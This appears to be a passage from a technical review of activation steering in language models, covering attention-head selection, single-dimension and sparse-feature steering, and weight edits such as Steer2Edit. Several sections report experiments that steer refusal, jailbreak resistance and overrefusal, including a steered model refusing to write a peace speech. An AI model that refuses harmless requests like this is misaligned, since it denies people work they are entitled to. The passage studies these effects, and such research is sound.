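The difference in strength may explain this. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads, and in each one the gap between the two groups of prompts has length 1. Steering 50 heads at α = 10 changes the heads' outputs, treated as one long vector, by √(50 × 10²), or about 71. Steering all 1,000 at α = 1 changes them by √1,000, or about 32. Steering the 50 heads therefore makes a change more than twice as large, and it pushes each of them ten times as far as the contrasting prompt would. This is only a sketch, since the gaps in real heads vary in size, but many of the best settings for selected heads did use strengths of 6 or more.

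Training the edit also made the choice of heads matter less. For each steering method, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran 18 comparisons, one for each combination of three models, three tasks and two baselines (probes and random heads). At least one of their head rankings significantly beat the baseline in 17 of the 18 comparisons with difference-in-means and 14 with mean steering, but in only 8 with ReFT, which trains the edit. Training can apparently make up for a poor choice of heads, at least on the prompts used for training.

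Transfer to new data varied widely. For each model and task, the researchers took the head ranking that worked best with difference-in-means vectors and tested it on prompts from other datasets. Success rates were 40–80% for refusal, 20–80% for verse and only 10–30% for sycophancy, where the new prompts came from people stating expert opinions. Heads that work perfectly on haiku feedback may therefore do little to reduce sycophancy in general.

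The refusal task also shows that steering can meet an experiment's definition of success without providing useful control. In one published example, the steered model refused to write a speech promoting peace on the grounds that this might glorify violence. This counted as a success because the experiment was meant to make the model refuse harmless requests.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Earlier work on facts gave a stronger reason to doubt that localisation helps. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied weight edits that make a model repeat a false fact, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. Editors often choose the layer by causal tracing, which adds noise to the university's name, restores the model's normal activations at a few layers, and measures how far the correct answer recovers. The layers with the most recovery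 are assumed to store the fact.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They then edited each fact at several layers with ROME, which changes one MLP matrix. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the default for ROME, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13.

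ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

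They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. This is plausible because a large enough addition to the residual stream at one layer can outweigh smaller additions at other layers.

These results concern MLP weights and short factual prompts, so they don't directly contradict the results for attention heads. The patching score also resembles the later steering edit much more closely than tracing resembles ROME, because patching moves a head's output towards its value on the verse prompt and steering does nearly the same thing. Hase and colleagues tested whether the problem was that tracing restores a true answer while ROME installs a false one, by matching the editing goal to tracing as closely as they could. They found a positive relationship when they used fine-tuning methods, but tracing still explained only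 about 3% of the variation.

Patching can also miss good places to steer. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical account of how to explain neural networks, considers an activation that is the same for every input. Copying it from one run to another changes nothing, so its patching score is zero, but setting it to a new value might still control the model. Difference-in-means would miss it too, because the two averages would be equal. A place that works well for steering also need not reveal how the model normally produces the behaviour.

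### How many heads does a task need?

Even a good ranking of heads doesn't show how many to use, and the best number varies a lot between models and tasks. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested "function vectors" on 11 word tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word, in up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier studies had usually tried only a few models.

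To build a function vector, researchers gave a model prompts with ten worked examples of a task and averaged each head's output. They ranked the heads by patching and summed the averages for the top-ranked heads. They then added this sum to the residual stream at one layer while the model processed a prompt with no examples. If a few heads encode the task, the model should now perform it.

With the default number of heads and strength, function vectors reached 90% of the score from five worked examples in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. Tuning both settings raised this to 52%. Task vectors, which copy the whole hidden state at one layer without selecting heads, reached that threshold in 35%. Selecting heads therefore worked better than copying the whole state only after tuning. The 52% figure is somewhat generous because it uses the best of 64 combinations of settings for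 each model and task.

A small set of heads was often enough for grammar, facts and translation into English. Translation from English into another language worked poorly with 2 to 32 heads and improved with 64 or 128. For country capitals in Mistral-7B-v0.3, the function vector had little effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the heads in the model.

Da Silva and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions gained more than base models from vectors built from many heads. They suggest that this training may spread a task over more of the model. If so, a method that works with three heads in one model may fail in a fine-tuned version of it.

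### When does selection pay?

Selection helps most when the edit has to be small, the vector comes from simple averages, and only some heads affect the behaviour. In the patching study, the average success rate with difference-in-means for verse was 0.36 with heads chosen by patching and 0.14 with random heads. It was 0.42 against 0.22 for refusal, and 0.76 against 0.59 for the haiku task. Across these three tasks, the relative advantage of selection was larger where random heads did worse.

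Selection can also reduce side effects without improving control. In one test of *LocUS* on Mistral-7B, steering every layer along its word-related directions cut toxicity from 0.237 to 0.010 but raised perplexity from 7.2 to 10.1. Steering only selected heads cut toxicity slightly less, to 0.020, but raised perplexity to just 8.2.

Sometimes the goal determines which heads need editing. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, wanted models to obey the operator's instructions when the user's conflict with them. For each prompt, they measured how much each set of instructions contributed through each head to the first word of the reply. They edited only the heads where the user's contribution was larger, strengthening the operator's instructions and weakening the user's. The other heads already favoured the operator, so there was no obvious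 reason to change them. On one set of conflicts, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's obedience to the operator from 6.8% to 83.5%.

Better rankings might increase the advantage of selection. All the scores described so far rate heads one at a time, which goes wrong when heads back each other up or do the same job. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that patching one head can miss its role if parallel paths compensate. A score like the one Zeng and colleagues used avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on removing the head. But it counts only a head's direct contribution to the next word, so it misses heads that affect it only through a later MLP layer.

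*Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) instead searched for heads as a group, and the resulting sets had more effect on two gender-bias tests than the top heads from a list. The comparison measured how strongly the heads influenced the model's answers, so it is still unclear whether steering such sets also works better.

Steering randomly chosen components is a surprisingly strong baseline even below the level of heads. When Feng and colleagues steered single dimensions in Gemma2-9B-it, selected dimensions scored 83.96 and random ones scored 79.08.

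A fair test for the humorous assistant would compare three edits at the same level of coherence: the chosen heads, the same number of random heads, and all heads at a low strength. The 16,200 settings in the patching study include all three, but Sankaranarayanan and colleagues reported success rates and MMLU accuracy separately instead of plotting trade-off curves.

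## Do single dimensions or sparse features allow finer control than heads?

An attention head in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat outputs 128 numbers, or dimensions, and editing the head usually shifts all of them. For finer control, some researchers have steered single dimensions. Others steer sparse features, which are directions learned by a separate network, each meant to represent one concept. Steering single dimensions has beaten steering whole heads on question-answering tasks, sometimes by very little, but researchers have rarely checked it for side effects. Steering sparse features has often badly damaged the generated text, and the result depends heavily on the choice of feature.

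### Steering one number at a time

As noted earlier, each number in an activation $x$ is the coefficient of one column of the weight matrix $W$ that multiplies it:

$$y = Wx = \sum_i x_i\, W_{:,i}$$

Feng and colleagues argue that different columns make different next words more likely, so shifting a whole head raises useful columns along with useless or harmful ones.

One test used BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and a single head in layer 27 of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. The unsteered model answered 70.52% correctly. Steering the whole head raised this to 71.56% with ITI and to 73.70% with SADI, a method that adapts the edit to each input. The test also steered every fourth dimension of the head on its own. Steering dimension 84 raised accuracy to 74.53%, while steering some others made the model worse. Steering four helpful dimensions together did better still, and adding two harmful ones lowered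 the result.

The gain from 73.70% to 74.53% is about 27 questions out of 3,270, and 74.53% is the best of 32 attempts, so luck may explain some of it. Steering may also have pushed the model towards "yes" regardless of the question. On a question whose answer was "yes", steering dimension 84 made "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. If the unsteered model answers "no" too often, such a push would raise its accuracy without making it better at picking the right answer to each question. Separate accuracies for the "yes" and "no" questions would show whether this happened.

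### Choosing dimensions by counting

LLaMA-2-7B-Chat has 32 layers with 4,096 head dimensions each, or 131,072 in total, which is too many to try one by one. Feng and colleagues' method, AUSteer, ranks them using contrastive pairs, such as a question with its correct answer and the same question with a wrong one. For dimension $i$ and pair $j$, it computes

$$m_i^j = x_i^{j,\text{pos}} - x_i^{j,\text{neg}}$$

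It then counts how often this difference is positive and how often it is negative. If $r_i^{\text{pos}}$ and $r_i^{\text{neg}}$ are the two fractions, the dimension's score is the larger one:

$$s_i = \max(r_i^{\text{pos}},\, r_i^{\text{neg}})$$

Here are three invented dimensions on five pairs:

| Dimension | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
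| A | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.32 | 0.8 |
| B | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 1.0 |
| C | +10 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +1.94 | 0.6 |

Dimension A is higher for the correct answer in four pairs out of five, so it scores 0.8. Dimension B ranks first because it is lower in every pair, although the differences are tiny. Dimension C has by far the largest mean, but only because of a single pair. Ignoring size lets AUSteer compare early layers with late ones, where activations tend to be larger, but it also means a dimension can rank highly while hardly varying.

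Five pairs would be far too few in practice, because a dimension unrelated to the task would get a perfect score one time in 16. Among 131,072 dimensions, about 8,000 would do so by chance. Feng and colleagues used up to 1,000 pairs per task, and with that many, an unrelated dimension would almost never score above 0.6. They found that 300 to 500 pairs worked about as well.

### The scaling rule

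AUSteer doesn't add a fixed vector. It multiplies each chosen activation:

$$\hat{x}_i = x_i + \gamma_i x_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \begin{cases} \alpha\, r_i^{\text{pos}} & \text{if } r_i^{\text{pos}} > r_i^{\text{neg}} \\ -\alpha\, r_i^{\text{neg}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At α = 10, dimension A has γ = 8, so an activation of 0.5 becomes 4.5. An activation of zero stays at zero, so the size of the edit varies from token to token.

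This rule preserves the activation's sign only when γ is positive, although Feng and colleagues describe it as sign-preserving. Dimension B has γ = −10, so the rule multiplies its activation by −9. The best values of α in their experiments ranged from 8 to 100, so any dimension with a negative γ would have changed sign. The rule can also move an activation in the wrong direction. Suppose a dimension is usually −1 for correct answers and −3 for wrong ones. Its differences are positive, so the rule amplifies it, and −1 becomes about −9, well beyond the value for wrong answers. The rule works on average, as the results below show, but probably not for the reason Feng and colleagues give.

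An edit to very few dimensions can also be extreme. For one model on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a sentence refers to, the best setting steered only two dimensions, at α = 100, which made each activation roughly 50 to 100 times its normal size.

### Accuracy with 100 dimensions or fewer

The main experiment covered three commonsense tests and two sets of maths problems. CAA, the residual-stream method in this comparison, adds a difference-in-means vector. The table gives average accuracy over the five tests:

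| Method | Numbers changed | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Gemma2-9B-it | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 56.01 | 78.21 | 78.64 |
| CAA, residual stream | 3,584 or 4,096 | 58.47 | 81.11 | 80.63 |
| ITI, whole heads | 128 or 256 per head | 58.97 | 81.17 | 80.16 |
| SADI, whole heads | 128 or 256 per head | 59.49 | 82.05 | 80.80 |
| AUSteer, head dimensions | up to 100 | 59.64 | 82.83 | 83.21 |
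| AUSteer, MLP dimensions | up to 100 | 61.34 | 83.96 | 81.50 |

One of the AUSteer variants came first on every model, which is impressive for so few dimensions. But the MLP variant changes the site as well as the number of dimensions, so the fairest test of single dimensions against heads compares AUSteer on heads with SADI on heads. AUSteer led that comparison by 0.15 points on LLaMA-2, 0.78 on Gemma and 2.41 on Qwen, and only the Qwen lead is clear.

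The scaling rule also accounts for some of the improvement. When Feng and colleagues replaced it with a fixed vector in Gemma's chosen dimensions, accuracy fell from 83.96 to 82.05, about one point above ITI and CAA, which also add fixed vectors. Choosing the dimensions mattered more, since steering the random dimensions mentioned earlier raised accuracy only 0.87 points above the unsteered model, about 15% of the full gain.

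Tuning seems to explain little of the result. Choosing α and the number of dimensions on 100 examples gave 61.03 on LLaMA-2, close to the 61.34 from the full search. That search stopped at 100 dimensions, and on one of the tests, steering 1,000 no longer improved the score.

Nearly all of these figures measure the target effect. Feng and colleagues tested each edit on the task they had tuned it for, so the figures don't show whether steering for BoolQ, for example, damages the model's arithmetic or politeness. The closest they came to a side-effect test was a human rating of fluency and diversity in open-ended replies, where AUSteer scored 0.1 to 0.2 points higher than SADI on a five-point scale. This suggests that steering a few dimensions leaves text about as readable as steering heads does. The dimensions chosen for different tasks hardly overlapped, which might limit interference, but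 a dimension outside the top 100 for arithmetic can still affect it.

### Is a single dimension a natural unit?

A head's 128 numbers affect later layers only through its slice of the output matrix. Take any invertible matrix $R$ of the right size, multiply the head's result by it, and multiply the output matrix by its inverse:

$$o_i W^O_i = (o_i R)(R^{-1} W^O_i)$$

The head's contribution to the stream is unchanged. Building $R$ into the head's value matrix would give a model that produces exactly the same text, but its dimension 84 would be a different mixture of the original 128 numbers. The architecture does not favor one set of axes over another.

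Training might still align some meanings with single dimensions, because common training algorithms adjust each weight separately. The wide variation that Feng and colleagues found doesn't show that training did this, since random directions within a head would also vary in their effects. A better test would compare the best of 32 dimensions with the best of 32 random directions.

In LLaMA-2, the MLP layer adds its 4,096 outputs one by one to the 4,096 numbers of the residual stream, so scaling output 1,300 changes number 1,300 of the stream. The AUSteer variant that scales these outputs therefore edits a few coordinates of the residual stream. There is a better case for treating the neurons inside the MLP layer as natural units, because the layer applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, so the choice of axes isn't arbitrary. But a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts,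 and one concept may involve many neurons, as *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) explains.

If a concept does spread over many dimensions, steering fewer of them makes the edit less precise. Suppose that the direction for humour has length 1 and lies equally across 100 dimensions, so each carries 0.1 of it. The table shows the push needed to move the assistant 9 units towards humour:

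| Dimensions steered | Length of push | Part unrelated to humour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 89.5 |
| 25 | 18 | 15.6 |
| 100 | 9 | 0 |

AUSteer's success doesn't contradict this. Most of its tests require a short answer, such as "yes" or a number. A few columns that favour the right words may be enough for that, but not for a funny reply of 300 tokens.

### What a sparse feature is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train to find better units than neurons. It turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $z$, then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

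$$z = \sigma(x W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = z W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function σ sets small values to zero, and training penalises both reconstruction errors and the number of features in use. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses Gemma-2-9B autoencoders in which each token activates only about ten of 131,000 features. Row $d_f$ of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the vector for feature $f$. If one feature fires on jokes and almost nothing else, its vector is an obvious candidate for steering the assistant towards humour.

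There are two common ways to use it. One adds $\alpha d_f$ to the activation, as with any steering vector. The other, called clamping, sets the feature's activation to a chosen value $c$ and rebuilds the rest. Because the autoencoder is imperfect, careful versions save the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$ and add it back. Everything except the chosen feature then cancels out:

$$x' = x + (c - z_f)\, d_f$$

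Clamping is therefore also a vector edit, but the size of the edit depends on how active the feature already was. Omitting the error term adds another side effect, because the model loses whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Arad and colleagues omit this term from their steering equations. In *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, clamping did worse on average than simple addition, though it worked better on the 9-billion-parameter model than on the 2-billion-parameter one.

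SAEs used for steering usually read from and write to the residual stream, so editing a feature targets a narrow set of concepts but can change many dimensions. In Gemma-2-9B, a single feature's vector can shift all 3,584 of them. As with heads, any advantage has to come from the vector's direction.

*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) applies difference-in-means to features and keeps only those with the largest differences. The resulting vector should, according to the paper, carry less unrelated material than an ordinary difference-in-means vector. This hope is plausible, and it also motivates selecting heads.

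Feng and colleagues directly compared all three kinds of edit on Gemma2-9B-it. STA, which uses SAE features to build a residual-stream vector, averaged 81.86, close to SADI's 82.05 on heads and below both versions of AUSteer, which edits single dimensions. Human readers rated STA's text quality at 4.4 out of 5, against 4.3 for AUSteer and 4.2 for SADI. On this evidence, sparse features are about as good as heads for these tasks and single dimensions are slightly better, but the comparison covers one model and barely measures side effects.

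### How much feature steering costs

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested a commercial tool called Auto Steer on two Llama models. The tool, made by the company Goodfire, takes a request such as "be funny", generates contrasting examples, finds SAE features that separate them, and chooses a value for each. The researchers tried 14 such requests on 171 MMLU questions and had the models reason in writing before answering. A judge model rated behaviour and coherence, with 5 as the top score:

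| Method | 8B: behaviour | 8B: coherence | 8B: accuracy | 70B: behaviour | 70B: coherence | 70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 52.9% | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Results varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. Models already answer MMLU questions in a professional tone, so steering added little there. Humour was almost absent without steering, and Auto Steer produced plenty of it, but the 8B model's accuracy fell to 32.2% and its coherence to 1.4.

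MMLU scores stayed steady in Izawa and colleagues' tests but fell in Sprejer and colleagues' tests, probably because the models in the latter had to write out their reasoning, which let errors build up. Sprejer and colleagues also counted a reply as wrong if it had no properly marked answer, so some of the lost accuracy reflects broken formatting.

They tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, so the trade-off between control and side effects at other strengths is unknown. A gentler setting might match the modest change that prompting achieved, with much less damage to coherence and accuracy. But on the 8B model, combining Auto Steer with a prompt beat Auto Steer alone on behaviour, coherence and accuracy, so stronger control doesn't fully explain the damage. The test is now hard to rerun with the same service because Goodfire has deprecated its SAE interface and API, according to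 a notice on its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*.

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a direct instruction in the system prompt also worked better than steering features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Safety is harder to achieve by prompting, because attackers try to override instructions. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), amplifying refusal features made a model more resistant to jailbreaks, including multi-turn attacks, but lowered its scores on several benchmarks, even for safe questions with no apparent connection to refusal.

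### The choice of feature

These failures could reflect poor features rather than a flaw in the approach. In AxBench, a model must follow an instruction while incorporating a given concept, and a judge scores fluency, instruction-following and use of the concept from 0 to 2 each. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. AxBench originally found that SAE steering did worse than almost every other method.

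Arad and colleagues argue that researchers had been choosing features by what activates them, when they should have chosen them by their effect on the model's output. One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma model activates on the word "primary", but steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school". Another, in layer 22, makes words about hair more likely but doesn't activate on them, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Features that detect particular inputs are common in early layers and features that influence the output are common in late ones, but a single feature is rarely good at both.

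Their "output score" identifies the second kind cheaply. They run the model once on a neutral phrase with the feature strongly amplified, and check whether the words that best match the feature's vector become likely. Filtering by this score raised the AxBench results on Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, a small trained change to the weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
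| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, AxBench's own test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's figures. Filtering multiplied their own unfiltered score by only 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, so the rest of the improvement must come from other differences in the set-up. The filtered averages also leave out features that failed the test, which may include the only feature for a concept an operator wants.

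Jørgensen and Hansen got similar results by changing the labels. They matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", kept the 50 best matches from each forum, and chose a steering strength for each one. On several forums, feature steering then did as well as LoRA but worse than prompting. They started with features that have a clear meaning and then looked for a label, which is easier than starting with a behaviour and looking for a feature. They still call feature steering an exercise in "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

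A feature's readable label also doesn't reliably show how well the feature steers. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and found a gap between how interpretable they were and how well they steered. This may be because SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, and *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) points out that features learned this way need not be causally useful. Probes had the same weakness when used to choose heads.

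Sparse features may not be natural units either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that steering improved when researchers added similar features to the ones with the best statistical scores. If a concept is split among several features, steering only the top one misses part of the concept, as steering a single dimension can.

Some side effects are predictable from the feature itself. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features in each of four models and measured how many other features moved at a later layer. To a first approximation, steering feature $f$ changes a later feature $j$ by

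$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla_h \phi_j(h)^\top d_f$$

where $\phi_j(h)$ is the activation of feature $j$ given the stream $h$. The more later features respond to the direction $d_f$, the wider the disturbance. Statistics that Duan computed before steering, such as how closely other features' vectors crowd around $d_f$, predicted part of this spread. Choosing features by these predictions reduced the spread in GPT-2-small and Llama-3.1-8B, and partially in Gemma-2-2B, but the benefit wasn't statistically clear in Pythia-70M. The best predictor also differed between models. Duan measured movement in features on Wikipedia text, so it remains to be seen whether the "clean" ones also preserve behaviour such as refusal.

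In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), features in crowded regions also pushed the model past a refusal threshold at a much lower α than isolated features did. Neighbouring features may have contributed to this effect, in which case the edit affected more concepts than it appeared to.

### Acting only when the feature is active

The clamping equation suggests a way to reduce the damage. Setting $c = 0$ gives

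$$x' = x - z_f\, d_f$$

The edit does nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive, because $z_f$ is zero there. The steered model therefore produces the same text as the unsteered one until the feature first fires. An ordinary steering vector changes the activations at every token where it is applied, whether or not the behaviour is present.

Suppose an operator wants the assistant to stop flattering users, and flattery occupies 100 of 10,000 tokens. If the feature fires on 90 of these and on 1% of the rest, the edit changes 189 tokens and misses 10 tokens of flattery. The encoder acts as a classifier, so the edit is only as selective as the encoder is accurate. Some damage can still spread to unedited tokens, because later tokens may attend to the edited ones.

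Amplifying a feature offers no such protection, because clamping it to a high value adds almost the full $c\,d_f$ wherever the feature is off, which for a sparse feature is nearly everywhere. This could explain why amplifying refusal features hurts performance on harmless questions. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* suggests instead that refusal features are entangled with general abilities. Both explanations may be true.

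Conditional edits therefore suit removing a behaviour better than adding one. To make a plain answer about the Colosseum funny, the operator has to steer while the humour feature is inactive. The operator could steer only when a second feature is active, such as one that fires on casual questions, but the jokes would then be appropriate only to the extent that this feature fires on questions that suit them.

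## Can the same control be built into the weights of a few components?

A steering vector works only while extra code adds it to the activations. Changing the weights instead removes the need for that code, so the edited model keeps its new behavior in any standard software. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a steering vector to choose which attention heads and MLP neurons to change, then edits their weights with a formula and no further training. The edited models had a better trade-off than steered ones, but the two methods differed in several ways, and storing the change in the weights is probably the least important difference.

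### From a steering vector to a weight edit

Sun and colleagues first compute a difference-in-means vector $v$ for the output of every attention layer and every MLP layer. They then treat each component in a layer separately. Each one adds $W_i h_i$ to the residual stream, where $h_i$ is its input and $W_i$ is a head's slice of the output matrix or a neuron's single column. The edit adds $\Delta W_i = \lambda_i u_i k_i^\top$ to the weights, so the component's output changes by

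$$\Delta W_i h_i = \lambda_i\,(k_i^\top h_i)\,u_i$$

Here $u_i$ sets the direction of the extra output, $k_i$ sets which inputs produce it, and $\lambda_i$ sets its size.

The **output direction** is the steering vector scaled to length one, $\hat v = v/\lVert v\rVert$. Any other direction would also add a component at right angles to $v$ to the stream.

**Input direction.** This is $W_i^\top \hat v$, also scaled to length one. The edit then acts in proportion to how much the component already writes along $\hat v$ for that input. Put together, the two choices give

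$$W_i + \Delta W_i = \left(I + \frac{\lambda_i}{\lVert W_i^\top \hat v\rVert}\,\hat v \hat v^\top\right) W_i$$

The edit therefore multiplies the part of the component's output that lies along $\hat v$ by a constant and leaves the rest unchanged. If the constant is 1.3, a head that adds 2 units of humour at one token now adds 2.6. If the head adds none while the assistant is writing the Colosseum's age, it still adds none. But a head that subtracts 2 units at a token now subtracts 2.6, so the edit can also reduce humour on some tokens.

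**Size.** Each component gets an alignment score, the cosine similarity between $v$ and the component's average output:

$$g_i = \cos(v,\, W_i\mu_i)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average input. The sizes are the values that maximise

$$\sum_i \left(g_i\lambda_i - \theta|\lambda_i| - \frac{c}{2}\lambda_i^2\right)$$

The first term rewards strengthening aligned components, and the other two penalise large edits. For a positive $\lambda_i$, the slope is $g_i - \theta - c\lambda_i$, which reaches zero at $(g_i - \theta)/c$. Negative values work the same way with the signs reversed, and if $|g_i|$ is below θ the best size is zero. This gives the soft-threshold rule:

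$$\lambda_i = \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i| - \theta,\, 0)}{c}$$

Take three components, a threshold θ of 0.3 and a scale factor $c$ of 1:

| Alignment | Amount beyond the threshold | Size of edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | none | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The rule strengthens the first component, leaves the second untouched and weakens the third, which was pushing against the behaviour. The complete update is

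$$\Delta W_i = \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i| - \theta,\, 0)}{c}\;\hat v\left(\frac{W_i^\top \hat v}{\lVert W_i^\top \hat v\rVert}\right)^{\!\top}$$

Sun and colleagues set θ and $c$ through two other numbers, ρ and α, with $\theta = \rho\alpha$ and $c = \rho(1-\alpha)$. Their α controls sparsity, not steering strength. For heads in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the middle of their search range is ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8, which gives a threshold of 0.16 and a scale factor of 0.04. A head with an alignment of 0.3 then gets an edit of size 3.5, so the rule can change heads a lot even if it selects few of them.

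### How well did the edited models do?

Sun and colleagues tested Steer2Edit on refusing harmful requests under jailbreaks, preferring true answers, and reasoning in fewer tokens, using two models for each goal. They compared it mainly with three activation-steering methods. They report that, at matched performance on other tasks, Steer2Edit beat the best of these methods by an average of 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the reasoning.

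They also compared it with ITI and AUSteer, which already select heads or single dimensions. In these results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, accuracy is the average over tests of arithmetic, programming and common sense:

| Method | Refusals under jailbreaks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| ITI, 96 heads | 70.5% | 27.2% |
| AUSteer, 100 MLP units | 77.2% | 30.2% |
| AUSteer, 2,000 attention units | 87.5% | 16.0% |
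| Steer2Edit | 88.2% | 28.0% |

Steer2Edit had the best combination of refusals and accuracy, although it lost 7.5 points of accuracy. The two other methods might have kept more accuracy at a lower strength, because every setting reported for them uses a strength of 5, the lowest in the search.

The edit's effect on accuracy varied widely in other models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which also accepts images, the edit lowered accuracy only from 76.6% to 76.0%, and the model refused 98.2% of jailbroken requests. Steering at the same accuracy reached 85.4% refusals. In LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, the edit raised refusals from 66.6% to 97.0% but cut accuracy from 51.8% to 35.7%. Some operators would prefer steering for this model, since it raised refusals to 78.9% and lowered accuracy only to 48.1%.

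A test of overrefusal gives better evidence of precision, because it measures the behaviour most likely to get worse. The unedited LLaMA-2-7B-Chat wrongly refused 60.1% of about 1,000 harmless requests that sounded risky. Steer2Edit raised this to 66.4%. At nearly the same overrefusal rate, 65.8%, steering refused only 60.5% of jailbroken requests, compared with 88.1% for Steer2Edit.

The truthfulness gains are less convincing. The test measures how often a model gives a true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one, so guessing would score about 50%. Steer2Edit raised LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's score from 40.3% to 53.1%. Another version of the edit scored 58.0% but got every question wrong on the accuracy benchmarks, so a broken model can score well on the truthfulness test.

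### How much comes from editing few components?

Sun and colleagues show the edits as heat maps but don't count them. For safety, the non-zero edits were mostly in a few attention heads in later layers. For truthfulness, they were also in a few heads, but in both early and late layers. For shortening the reasoning, however, the best edits changed many MLP neurons across the network and barely changed the heads. Steer2Edit therefore also beat steering when its edit changed many components.

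The thresholds differ in the same way. In the final search for the safety edit in LLaMA-2, only neurons with an alignment of at least 0.245 were changed. For reasoning length in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the threshold was between about 0.03 and 0.16. *ThinkEdit* (2025), an earlier method from the same group, found attention heads that drive overly short reasoning and removed the short-reasoning direction from their weights. The two methods may locate reasoning length differently because *ThinkEdit* prevents unusually short reasoning, while the newer method shortens ordinary reasoning.

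To see which parts of the formula mattered, Sun and colleagues changed them one at a time. This table gives the results for one model per goal:

| Version | LLaMA-2: refusals | LLaMA-2: accuracy | Gemma-2-2B: truthfulness | Gemma-2-2B: accuracy | Qwen3-4B: reasoning tokens | Qwen3-4B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88.2% | 28.0% | 57.0% | 44.4% | 3,467 | 79.0% |
| Same number of components, hard cut-off | 41.3% | 18.6% | 58.0% | 26.5% | 6,506 | 47.6% |
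| No threshold | 0.05% | 6.3% | 58.0% | 45.1% | 22,476 | 17.6% |
| Average input as the input direction | 87.9% | 21.8% | 55.8% | 44.7% | 3,266 | 51.1% |

Removing the threshold, so that every component gets some change, ruined LLaMA-2 and Qwen but slightly improved Gemma on both measures. Sparsity is therefore important in some models. A hard cut-off that edited the same number of components did much worse than the full method on all three, so how the method divides the strength among the chosen components also matters.

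The damage from removing the threshold may come from the size of the total push rather than the number of components edited. Suppose ρ is 0.7 and α is 0.1 for Qwen, both within the searched range. Setting α to zero raises the edit for a neuron with an alignment of 0.3 only from 0.37 to 0.43, but it also adds edits to every neuron with an alignment below 0.07. Each edited component moves the stream towards the target behaviour on its average input, so thousands of small edits can add up to a large push. The ablation reports only one setting per version, but a full trade-off curve would show whether a weaker edit without a threshold also does damage.

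The alignment score also has to be normalised. Without normalisation, components in layers with large outputs dominated, and average accuracy over the six models fell from 54% to 9%. Izawa and colleagues could find their style heads with an unnormalised score because they ranked heads within a single layer.

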